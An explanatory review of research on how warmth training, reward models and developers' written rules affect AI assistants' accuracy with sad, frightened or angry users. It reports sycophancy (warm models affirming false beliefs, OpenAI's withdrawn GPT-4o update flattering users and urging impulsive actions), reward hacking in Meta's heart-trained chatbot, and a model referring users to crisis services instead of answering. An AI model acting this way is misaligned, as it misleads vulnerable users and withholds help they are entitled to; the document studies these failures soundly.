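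When the user was sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness did not change it significantly, and admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.24 points. In the Nature version, Ibrahim and colleagues call the effect of sadness a 60% increase in the gap, while in the preprint they wrote that the gap nearly doubled. Both versions report 11.9 points for sadness, but the preprint compared it with 6.8, the simple average of the five models' gaps. The Nature version uses 7.43, which is a fairer baseline because it comes from the same kind of statistical model as the 11.9.

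When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. On average across the five models in the preprint, a false belief raised the original models' error rate from about 19% to 24% and the warm models' from about 25% to 32%. Most of the gap therefore existed before the user said anything false. Across all the forms, the preprint estimates that a false belief widened the gap by about 3.4 points.

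The study is also known for finding that warm models are about 40% more likely to affirm a false belief. That figure appears to come from comparing total error rates, so it would include errors the warm models made even when the user expressed no belief.

### The headline range of 10 to 30 points

According to the study's summary, warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 points higher, which seems inconsistent with an average increase of 7.43. The preprint's results for each model explain most of the difference. The table shows each model's percentage-point increase in errors after warmth training, across all four kinds of question.

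| Model | Plain | Sad | False belief | Sad, with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

When the user was both sad and mistaken, warmth training lowered accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points in four of the five models. The change was outside that range for most of the plain questions, and for GPT-4o in all of these columns. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate", which is easy to misread as a typical result. On plain questions, the average share of correct answers fell from about 81% to 75%.

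Sadness widened the gap for both Llama models and Qwen but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. Anger also had opposite effects that the averages don't show, widening Qwen's gap to 15.5 points and narrowing Mistral-Small's to 9.2. Sadness is therefore a serious risk for some warm models, but not all of them.

### Sadness and the capital of France

A user's sadness isn't evidence about the capital of France, so it should change only the tone of the answer. A good reply might be "I'm sorry things have been so hard lately. It's Paris." The reply could also offer comfort by saying that London is a common guess in quizzes, but only if that's true.

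A sad sentence lowered the original models' accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the five models. Similarly, emotional sentences hardly affected ordinary models' answers to exam questions. The sad sentence lowered the warm models' accuracy by 5.2 points, while a happy sentence lowered it by only 0.2. Both versions contained the same remark about talking to friends, so that remark cannot explain the 5.2-point drop.

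A patient's sadness can be medical evidence, for example of depression. But the researchers had reworded the medical questions to be about a relative, such as the user's 15-year-old brother, so the user's sadness had no bearing on the diagnosis.

A stated belief is different because people who offer an answer are often right, so a model that is unsure can reasonably give some weight to "I think it's London". It should give the same weight whether the user is sad or cheerful, since sadness doesn't make the user more likely to be right. Yet when users stated a false belief, the average gap was 14.7 points if they were sad and 10.0 if they were happy.

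People make a similar mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship, and find it harder to be blunt with a friend who is struggling. Models learn from text that people wrote, so training on warm language may bring out both these habits and any tendency to soothe that the models learned from human judges' choices.

### What the controls rule out

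A broad loss of ability from warmth training is unlikely to explain the larger models' results. The researchers tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and most scores barely changed. The clear exception was Llama-8B, which fell by 8.6 points on MMLU, though the preprint also shows a fall of about 2 points for GPT-4o. Developers who rely on such tests could therefore miss the problem.

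Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, which might make it more willing to repeat conspiracy theories, but the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The warm models also wrote shorter replies (734 characters on average, compared with 877), but warmth training still raised the error rate by 6.99 points after adjustment for length.

For the most important control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, but with replies in a direct, unemotional style. (The preprint covered only Qwen and Llama.) The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. So fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

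The cold control does not rule out damage from the fine-tuning itself, however, because learning to be direct might improve a model's answers enough to hide it. A better comparison would train a model on the original replies, without making them warmer or colder.

Finally, to test whether the loss depends on training, the researchers took the original models and told them to be warm in a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Qwen's accuracy still fell, by 4.1 points on plain questions and by 10.3 when the user was sad and mistaken. Llama-70B's accuracy rose by 4.4 points on plain questions and fell by 3.7 when the user was sad and mistaken. Warm instructions therefore reduced accuracy less consistently than warmth training did.

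### Is warmth to blame, or the training?

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* added the missing control in October 2026. It trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, with either the original replies or warm rewrites of them. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
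|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76 | 69 | 71 |
| General knowledge | 56 | 49 | 50 |
| Medicine | 64 | 59 | 59 |

On these three tests, the models lost about as much accuracy when the replies were not warm, so warm wording did no further damage. The researchers attribute the loss to distribution shift, since the models were trained on long, varied chats but tested on single questions.

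This is a strong objection to blaming warmth for every error in the Nature study. It is especially plausible for plain questions, where the user expresses no false belief or sadness for a warm model to respond to. But the later study trained on about ten times as many conversations and used only models with around 8 billion parameters, so its training may have done more damage regardless of warmth.

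One of its three models, Llama-3.1-8B, was also in the Nature study. There, warmth training raised the model's error rate by only 0.3 points on plain questions, but by 2.6 points when the user was happy and 13.0 when the user was sad. It isn't obvious why general damage from training would depend so much on the user's mood. Settling this would require testing a model trained on the original replies with questions from sad users, which neither study did.

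The later study also cannot show whether warmth increases sycophancy. On its test, which covered philosophy, politics and research opinions, the models sided with the user more than 93% of the time even before warmth training, so there was little room for an increase.

### The rewritten replies and the choice of models

GPT-4o may have weakened some corrections when it made the replies warmer. For example, it might have changed "No, that's wrong" to "I can see why you'd think that, though it may not be quite right." Both replies contain the same fact, but a model trained on thousands of such rewrites could learn to contradict people less. A check of 50 replies could easily miss a small change in emphasis.

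The cold replies provide a partial answer. According to the preprint, the researchers made them by removing the warmth from the warm replies. If the rewrite that added warmth had also introduced factual errors, the cold models should have learned them too. But the rewrite that removed warmth also removed reassurance and validation, so it could have made weak corrections firm again. The experiment therefore shows that training models to be warm in this way is risky, but not which part of the method is responsible.

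That matters because the instructions combined friendliness with validating the user's feelings, and a reply can do one without the other. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that other ways of producing warmth may have different effects. But they argue that many makers of companion and counselling apps will use simple fine-tuning like theirs, so the result matters even if the largest developers have better methods.

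All five models are now well behind the best ones. GPT-4o, the most accurate of them, was also the least affected by sadness. This is weak evidence that stronger models are better at separating feelings from facts, since it comes from only one model, and especially since OpenAI's fine-tuning service works differently from the method the researchers used on the other four.

When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*. The announcement described small touches such as "Good question", a much milder change than writing like a closest friend. OpenAI's tests had missed sycophancy before. The company withdrew an update to GPT-4o for being too sycophantic. Its evaluations had generally looked good before release, although some expert testers were uneasy about the model's tone, as OpenAI explained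 in *expanding on sycophancy*.

The study also leaves out fear, the feeling most relevant to someone with a sudden headache. Its medical questions, like those in other exam-based tests, cannot show whether a warm model would tell a sad patient to wait when they should go to hospital.

### Keeping the warmth without the errors

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding models for warmth and accuracy together, or training them on examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Researchers tried several related approaches in 2026, with mixed results.

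The simplest fix is to give a model better instructions. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat* compared a minimal prompt with one that asked for warmth in every reply and one that limited warmth. The limited version told the model to acknowledge an emotional user's feelings in a sentence or two, then help, and never to agree with a false claim in order to be supportive. GPT-4o rated the empathy of the replies to counselling questions from 1 to 5.

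| Instructions | GPT-4o-mini: empathy | GPT-4o-mini: medical accuracy | Llama-8B: empathy | Llama-8B: medical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 3.67 | 75.6% | 3.47 | 55.0% |
| Warm in every reply | 4.34 | 73.2% | 4.67 | 42.6% |
| Limited warmth | 3.79 | 76.6% | 3.77 | 61.4% |

The limited-warmth prompt made both models slightly more empathetic and no less accurate, but the fully warm prompt made them much more empathetic. Another version, which told the model not to add unnecessary warmth, made GPT-4o-mini less empathetic than the minimal prompt did. The model seems to have treated warmth as unnecessary even in counselling.

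The researchers also built a training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. In one version, every reply was warm. In the other, the tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, firm for correcting mistakes, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Training on the always-warm version hardly affected general knowledge or medical accuracy, which suggests that suitable training data can prevent much of the loss.

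Varying the tone did not prevent every loss. One test, drawn from the same collection as the Nature study's conspiracy questions, measured whether models stay honest when asked to produce disinformation. The always-warm version lowered the honesty scores of all three models, by 9 to 23 points. With a varied tone, two models lost 6 and 8 points and the third gained 20. There was no version with the original tone, so the effect of warmth is again hard to isolate. The models' empathy scores for counselling also rose much less than after the broader warmth training, or even fell, so some of the accuracy may have survived because the models did not become much warmer.

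The researchers then added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to the questions and tested Llama, the model most sensitive to wording, and a DeepSeek model, the least sensitive. Accuracy on a set of medical reasoning questions fell in five of six comparisons. The largest drop, from 43% to 29%, came from the original Llama, which sometimes directed the user to crisis services instead of answering. Those referrals treated the emotion as the whole problem and ignored the question, which is the opposite mistake from agreeing with a sad user. After training on the task-specific examples, Llama lost only about 4 points, whether its replies were always warm or varied in tone. A model can therefore become better at answering emotional users even as it becomes warmer.

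A preliminary experiment used reinforcement learning, scoring each of a model's practice replies mainly for empathy, with smaller rewards for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. The model's empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92 and its medical accuracy did not fall, but its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 35% to 29%. Although the quality score included a judgement of accuracy, nobody checked the replies against correct answers during training. This was a single run with one small model, so it is weak evidence of what rewarding both warmth and verified accuracy could achieve.

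Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, instead made the users in the training conversations more disagreeable and had the assistant respond warmly while calming the conversation down. Models trained this way stayed warm and complied with fewer harmful requests than models given ordinary warmth training. This suggests that a model can learn to be kind without giving in, but Cheung and Yang did not test whether it would correct a sad user's mistake, which is different from refusing a harmful request.

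## How reward models score replies to emotional messages

Warmth training teaches a model to imitate caring replies. Reward models, which score an assistant's replies during training, can have a similar effect if they score soothing replies to upset users too highly.

### Only the gap between replies counts

Most reward models learn from choices between two replies to the same message. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, a study of the social opinions that reward models favour, describes the usual framework, the Bradley-Terry model. It converts two scores into the probability that one reply beats the other. If x is the user's message, y1 and y2 are the replies and r is the score, then:

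P(y1 beats y2) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ gives 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% for a lead of 1 point, and about 88% for a lead of 2 points.

Now split the score into a part a(x), which depends only on the user's message, and a part b(x, y), which also depends on the reply:

r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) = [a(x) + b(x, y1)] − [a(x) + b(x, y2)] = b(x, y1) − b(x, y2)

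When a reward model compares two replies to the same message, any part of the score that depends only on the message cancels out. If the model takes 5 points off every reply to a distressed message, both replies lose 5 points and the same one wins. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding any function of the message alone to the reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best assistant under the usual training objective. A user's distress therefore matters only if it changes the difference between the two replies' scores, and it changes which reply wins only if it reverses their order.

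The message-only part matters when developers compare replies to different messages. If a developer keeps only the highest-scoring 30% of a large collection of replies for further training, a 5-point deduction for distressed messages could remove most of the replies to upset users. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) studied this kind of selection and found that subtracting an estimate of the message-only part made the selected replies less helpful for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The message-only part therefore carried some useful information, even though Bradley-Terry training leaves it undetermined. These averages don't show whether replies to distressed users gain or lose from it.

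### How a soothing wrong answer can win

Suppose a user writes that a headache went from nothing to its worst within a minute, and asks whether it can wait until morning. The right advice is to go to hospital now. An assistant might give any of three replies:

| Type of reply | Reply |
|---|---|
| Plain and correct | No. Go to an emergency department now. |
| Soothing and wrong | That sounds horrible, but it's almost certainly tension. Rest tonight and see how you feel tomorrow. |
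| Warm and correct | That sounds horrible, and I'm sorry. Please go to an emergency department now, and ask someone to go with you. |

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for correct advice. It gives 0.5 points for comfort when the user sounds calm and 2.5 when the user sounds upset, because raters like comfort more when the user sounds upset. It also subtracts 1 point from every reply to an upset user, whatever the reply contains.

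| Type of reply | Score if the user is calm | Score if the user is upset |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Soothing and wrong | 0.5 | 2.5 − 1 = 1.5 |
| Warm and correct | 2.5 | 4.5 − 1 = 3.5 |

When the user is calm, the plain correct reply scores 1.5 points higher than the soothing wrong one, which gives it an 82% chance of winning. When the user is upset, it scores 0.5 points lower and its chance falls to 38%. The 1-point deduction doesn't change either result.

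The reward model learns such gaps from raters' choices. If 62% of raters pick the soothing wrong reply when the user is upset, the model learns a gap equal to the natural logarithm of 62/38, or about 0.5. Those raters may be choosing by tone because they don't know that this kind of headache is dangerous, rather than because they value comfort above truth.

Training can turn the preference of a small majority of raters into consistent behavior. In best-of-n sampling, the assistant writes several replies to a message and the developer trains it on the one with the highest score. If the only candidates are the plain correct reply and the soothing wrong one, the developer always trains it on the wrong one, even though 38% of raters would have rejected that reply.

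The warm correct reply scores higher than the other two, so the assistant learns to be both warm and correct if it writes such replies often enough. But the truth may be upsetting, and "go to an emergency department now" cannot comfort a frightened person as much as "it's almost certainly tension". If the alarming advice removed four-fifths of the comfort, the warm correct reply would score 1.5, the same as the soothing wrong one.

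### Positive words and exclamation marks

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested whether real reward models favour positive language. They had ten open reward models score every possible one-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" (A token is a word or piece of a word, and each model has between about 128,000 and 256,000 of them.) They then compared the scores with two standard lists that rate the emotional tone of English words.

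Positive words scored higher than negative ones, as they should for that question. In eight of the ten models, an increase in positivity among positive words also raised the score more than a similar increase among negative words.

The higher scores for positive words depended on the question, however. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, and on average the models became more sensitive to differences among negative words. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters which reply is better, and never which is worse, may leave reward models less able to tell bad replies apart. That would be a problem for distressed users, for whom the difference between a clumsy reply and a dangerous one matters a great deal. But one-word answers to a general question are weak evidence of how a model would score a paragraph of advice.

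Longer replies can also score higher because of their style. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which FsfairX, an open reward model, scored two explanations of why leaves change colour in autumn. One was short and correct. The other opened with "Sure!", used bold text and attributed the colours to an invented "autumn hormone". The false answer scored −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that lead gives the false answer only a 50.4% chance of being preferred, but best-of-n sampling would pick it over the correct one every time.

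They also sorted the pairs in a standard test by whether the better reply had more or fewer exclamation marks than the worse one. FsfairX chose correctly in 90.8% of the pairs where the better reply had more, and in 71.1% where it had fewer. A much larger model was more accurate, but its accuracy still fell from 97.9% to 90.7%. The two groups of pairs may differ in other ways, so exclamation marks may not explain the whole difference.

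### Meta's "love" reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so the researchers built a set of a million examples in which 10% had one. Each example contained the reply and up to ten previous turns of the conversation.

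The replies this model scored highest were emotionally rich, and many were farewells. One ended, "Take care of yourself and know you're loved." The model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone.

Meta trained this model on single replies rather than pairs. It estimates the chance that a reply will get a heart, so its score may partly reflect the user's mood. Someone who has just written "thank you so much!" may give almost any reply a heart. Han and colleagues recognize the problem, but in a test on other data, training on single replies lowered accuracy at choosing the better of two replies by only 3%. Meta also used the score to pick the best of four replies to the same message, where any bonus for the user's good mood would apply to all four and not affect the choice.

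The researchers trained three versions of a chatbot on a combination of love, helpfulness and safety scores, varying only the weight of the love score. They then tested each version on at least a million real prompts.

| Weight of the love score | Change in love reactions | Average helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
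| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase took the rate from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to about 128. The largest gains came in emotional uses such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also said goodbye in conversations that weren't ending, because replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

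Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This may be the most worrying result for users with symptoms, because an assistant often has to ask what is unusual about a pain before it can interpret a word like "unbearable". In one example, a user says they are having a bad day, and the lower-scoring reply ends by asking, "What's on your mind?" The higher-scoring reply omits that question, adds that "tough times are temporary" and offers a list of resources.

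The results do not show that the chatbot told more falsehoods, because the helpfulness score comes from another reward model and does not count errors. But a score that barely distinguishes true from false does little to penalize a comforting reply that is false, so the other scores have to do that.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had added users' approval to its own training a few months earlier. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

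According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated GPT‑4o flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies, so it probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

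This explanation fits Meta's results, where giving more weight to users' hearts lowered the helpfulness score. But OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and called its explanation an early assessment. Its account includes no test of the same update without the thumbs ratings. User feedback probably contributed to the sycophancy, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

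OpenAI's checks before release had a related weakness. The company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and let that result outweigh its expert testers' unease. If a model has learned to please users, testing whether users are pleased will not reveal the problem. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy at the time, and said it would add one.

### Reward models built for empathy

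Some developers reward empathy deliberately. *PERM* (2026), a method for training more empathetic models, scores a reply partly by simulating the user's reaction. A polite, factually correct reply that gives no comfort scores lower than one that validates the user's emotion. In a sample reaction, the simulated user says the uncomforting reply "doesn't actually make me feel any better". This is a reasonable way to measure empathy, but a developer who used it alone would reward comfort over correctness. PERM also includes a separate question about whether the reply addresses the user's concrete problem.

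In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained an empathy reward model for an AI companion. They selected human-written conversations in which the user needed empathy. Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred what kind of person the user was and what they needed at that moment, then wrote five replies and graded each from 1 to 5. The people who had labelled the conversations checked the results. Gemini rewrote the weaker replies into a "golden" version, which the researchers paired with lower-scoring replies.

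They used the pairs to train two judges, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, which write out their reasoning before choosing a reply. A judge got credit only if it picked the right reply both when that reply was shown first and when it was shown second, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Judge | Conversations from the same annotators | Replies written by a different model |
|---|---|---|
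| 8 billion parameters | 83.2% | 53.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a very long prompt | 88.8% | 92.0% |

The trained judges did much worse when the model Kimi-K2 had written the replies. They had probably learned some incidental patterns in the replies they were trained on, along with what makes a reply empathetic. An assistant in training also produces new kinds of reply, so the lower figures may better predict how a judge performs during that training.

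A reward model with high test accuracy can still train an assistant badly. The researchers also trained a conventional reward model, which outputs a number, on the same pairs. Its accuracy was 98.0% and 78.3% on the two tests. But when they used it to train an assistant, the assistant's replies quickly grew until they hit the length limit. The better replies in the training pairs were usually longer, so the reward model had learned to give longer replies higher scores. The 32-billion-parameter judge, which compared each new reply with a fixed reference reply, largely avoided this problem.

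The assistant scored 42.7% on a test of general knowledge in Chinese before training with the empathy judge and 42.6% after, so an empathy reward does not have to make a model less knowledgeable. But the test contains ordinary factual questions, so it may not detect the problem found in some warm models, which made many more errors only when the user was sad.

People's own ratings are another possible source of training data. *From Measurement to Expertise* (Shayegani, Suh and colleagues, 2025) uses 672 conversations in which people rated how much empathy they wanted before talking to a chatbot and how much they felt they had received afterwards. People wanted far more empathy in distressing situations than when learning a skill, so an empathy score should depend on what the user is dealing with.

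A general reward model trained on these ratings predicted them with a correlation of 0.43, so it explained about 18% of the variation between conversations. The researchers also trained separate reward models for different kinds of task. These scored an empathetic rewrite of a conversation higher than the original, and the original higher than a deliberately unempathetic version.

The researchers then trained small add-ons for chatbots, called adapters, on the empathetic rewrites. In distressing, social and personal situations, one chatbot's score rose from 0.27 to 0.87 out of 1. But the same definition of empathy shaped both the rewrites and the reward models, so the rise mainly shows that the chatbot learned that definition. Empathy ratings do not measure accuracy. All of these reward models were built on FsfairX, the model that gave the higher score to the false explanation of autumn leaves.

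### Does the user's emotion change the ranking?

None of these studies shows that a reward model scores comfort more highly when the user is upset, which reversed the ranking in the headache example. A reward model might instead score comfort equally highly for all users, and an assistant trained on it would then be too soothing with calm users as well.

The evidence is indirect and points in both directions. Changing "greatest" to "worst" reversed which words the reward models preferred, so a single word in the user's message can change their preferences. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) had reward models choose between morally acceptable and unacceptable actions. One model chose the acceptable action in 39.4% of pairs when the prompt was a generic question and in 99.6% when it gave clearer instructions.

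*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that a reward model's ranking of solutions to mathematics problems stayed fairly stable even when the question was removed. A reward model's scores might also be little affected by how a user feels, but the finding may not carry over to emotional messages, because a mathematical solution usually makes clear what the question was, while a comforting reply could suit hundreds of different messages.

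In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short statements to the start of replies. They gave a reward model two copies of the same legal advice, one beginning "I am a woman" and the other "I am a man". The model scored the first copy higher about 90% of the time. When they added the same statement to both a good reply and a bad one, the model's accuracy in ranking them changed by less than half a percentage point. Shared statements about gender therefore had almost no effect on the ranking. A user's fear may work differently, because it could lead the model to score comforting replies higher.

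No published study appears to have varied only the user's emotion and measured how reward models rank the same replies, but several come close. *Reward Auditor* (2025) changes the typing errors, punctuation and emphasis in users' messages and tests whether a reward model's preferences hold. *RMGAP* (2026) keeps four replies fixed and rewrites the prompt so that a different reply should win. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how models refuse requests, uses five reward models to score five response strategies under three conditions.

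The missing experiment would combine these methods. Researchers would write each message in a calm version and an upset one with the same facts, and pair both with the same plain correct reply, soothing wrong reply and warm correct reply. For each pair of messages, they would calculate how far the user's distress moves the gap:

shift = [r(upset, soothing) − r(upset, plain)] − [r(calm, soothing) − r(calm, plain)]

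In the headache example, the shift is 0.5 − (−1.5) = 2 points. Any part of the score that depends only on the message cancels here too. Ghazaryan and Dönmez point out that each reward model has its own scale, so a shift of 2 may be large for one model and small for another. To compare models, researchers should count how often the soothing wrong reply overtakes the plain correct one.

The test would need a third version of each message, with an unemotional sentence of the same length, because rewording alone can change a ranking. The replies should also make sense for every version, since "I can see you're terrified" would rightly lose points as an answer to a calm user. Human raters should judge the same pairs to show whether a reward model reproduces the raters' preference for comfort or exaggerates it.

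A user's emotion should change the ranking in some cases. When the user is upset, the warm correct reply should score higher relative to the plain correct one, since the two differ only in tone. If the user is too panicked to drive, a reply that suggests calling an ambulance should move above one that suggests driving to hospital. But the soothing wrong reply should not score higher relative to either correct one just because the user is frightened.

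If reward models failed this test, telling them to ignore the user's mood might not be enough. Elle found no evidence that adding context to the prompt could steer reward models away from their social biases. Kumar and colleagues had more success expanding the training data, which reduced the effect of their added statements. Developers could similarly add upset versions of calm messages to the training pairs and keep the correct reply marked as the better one.

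## What developers' written rules tell assistants to do with distress

Developers shape an assistant with written rules as well as rewards. A written rule can correct a reward that favours comfort over truth, if the model follows it. OpenAI's rules for its GPT models are called the Model Spec, and the company announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which plays a large part in training its model, Claude. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September.

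Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's document as a set of principles and rules for action, and Anthropic's as an account of good character. Both documents describe how each company wants its models to behave, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Comfort, honesty and the user's own choice

OpenAI now organizes the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care covers attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

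OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance so that GPT's manner can adapt to what people prefer. Mowshowitz found that references to kindness and a section on loving humanity were gone, and argues that these were never just matters of style. A frightened user may notice little difference if GPT still works out that it should respond gently to fear. But a furious user may prefer a furious reply, so a rule that style should follow preference doesn't protect against emotional mirroring.

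Anthropic allows Claude to give emotional support and to choose, out of compassion, what to emphasize, but not to mislead anyone, even with a white lie. Mowshowitz observes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that this is stricter than the code many good people live by. For example, Claude may not tell a frightened person "I'm sure it's nothing," even to be kind, unless it is sure. Sad users most need this rule, because some warm models made far more errors when the user was sad.

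To avoid sycophancy, OpenAI tells GPT to approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask it to argue one side, but Newsroom America reports that GPT should not assume the user wants this based on what it thinks they would like to hear. Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage dependence that is against their interests. The Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* objects that language models still tend to affirm users and respond to their emotions with apparent empathy, which can draw people into a feedback loop over a long conversation. This objection is more about how the models behave than about the rules, so it can only be answered by measuring that behavior.

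Both companies also warn against paternalism. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it does so because it values human autonomy and does not want to settle moral questions for everyone. The new Spec applies this to users with strong feelings, such as someone who asks for help with an angry email they might regret sending. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, GPT may raise the possibility of regret and help the user think it over, but may not treat its own prediction as the user's decision.

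Suppose a user writes, "I'm DONE. Write my resignation and send it NOW." GPT could draft the letter, mention that resigning today might forfeit a bonus, and ask whether to send it tonight or in the morning. If the user confirms, GPT should send it. The anger is a reason to check once, because people sometimes regret what they do in anger, but it isn't evidence about whether the job is bad.

### What a user's tone may change

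OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority, and the ranking determines how much a user's tone can change the assistant's behavior. A user can override guidelines, the lowest level, without saying so. For instance, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Overriding the defaults one level up takes an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz reports that this ranking is essentially the same in the new version.

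A joking message can therefore make GPT's reply more relaxed without the user asking, but it should not remove a warning. For ChatGPT and its other consumer products, OpenAI promises easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and it doesn't let personalization override anything above guideline level. Together these come close to a rule that a user's casual tone may change the style of a reply but not its substance.

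The new Spec also covers what GPT may conclude about a user. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a German account of the new section on context, explains that GPT should distinguish what a user said from what GPT has inferred. When a matter is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake could have serious consequences, GPT should state its assumption or ask. A user who writes "I'm terrified" has stated a feeling, but GPT is inferring panic if the only sign of it is a row of capitals.

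Some rules treat distress as evidence of risk, mainly in conversations about mental health. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by February 2025 the Spec had sections on supporting users in mental health discussions and on preventing imminent harm. In October 2025, OpenAI named three priorities in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. It wants ChatGPT to notice indirect signs of suicide risk, to avoid affirming unfounded beliefs that may be connected with distress, and to guide people towards friends, family or a professional when appropriate.

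Anthropic's rules for Claude distinguish distress from danger. When a life is at risk, Claude should point people to emergency services or basic safety information, even if the business deploying it has instructed otherwise. A user talking through a personal struggle can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, but only if there are no signs of risk. Anthropic also gives Claude guidelines for particular subjects, and these guidelines take priority over general helpfulness.

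OpenAI's provision on indirect signs of suicide risk comes closest to a rule about understatement, but it doesn't cover physical complaints such as headaches. None of the provisions covers exaggeration or specifies how much a user's usual way of writing should affect how an assistant interprets a message, so a developer could comply with all of them and still build an assistant that treats every message in capitals as a medical emergency.

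### Measuring compliance

OpenAI has published the most direct figures on its own rules. It consulted more than 170 mental health experts and updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. In *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it reports that the update cut responses that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. It also had an automated grader score the old and new models on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI gives these shares of replies that complied with its guidance:

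| Type of conversation | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% |

The gains are large, but the final scores are less exact than they look. Clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A grader's score of 97% compliance therefore reflects one interpretation of a standard that experts interpret differently.

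A separate set of tests uses OpenAI's "not_unsafe" measure, in which a language model checks only that a reply contains nothing the company's policies disallow. A cold reply could pass, and so could one that sent a mildly worried person to a crisis line. The measure helps catch dangerous replies, but it cannot show whether the assistant judged the user's state correctly.

Outsiders can test whether models follow a company's rules too. *SpecEval* (2025) generates prompts designed to probe each published rule and has a language model judge the answers. In one example, the rule calls for rational optimism. GPT-4.1 broke it by making unrealistic guarantees, which an anxious user might welcome, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave balanced encouragement.

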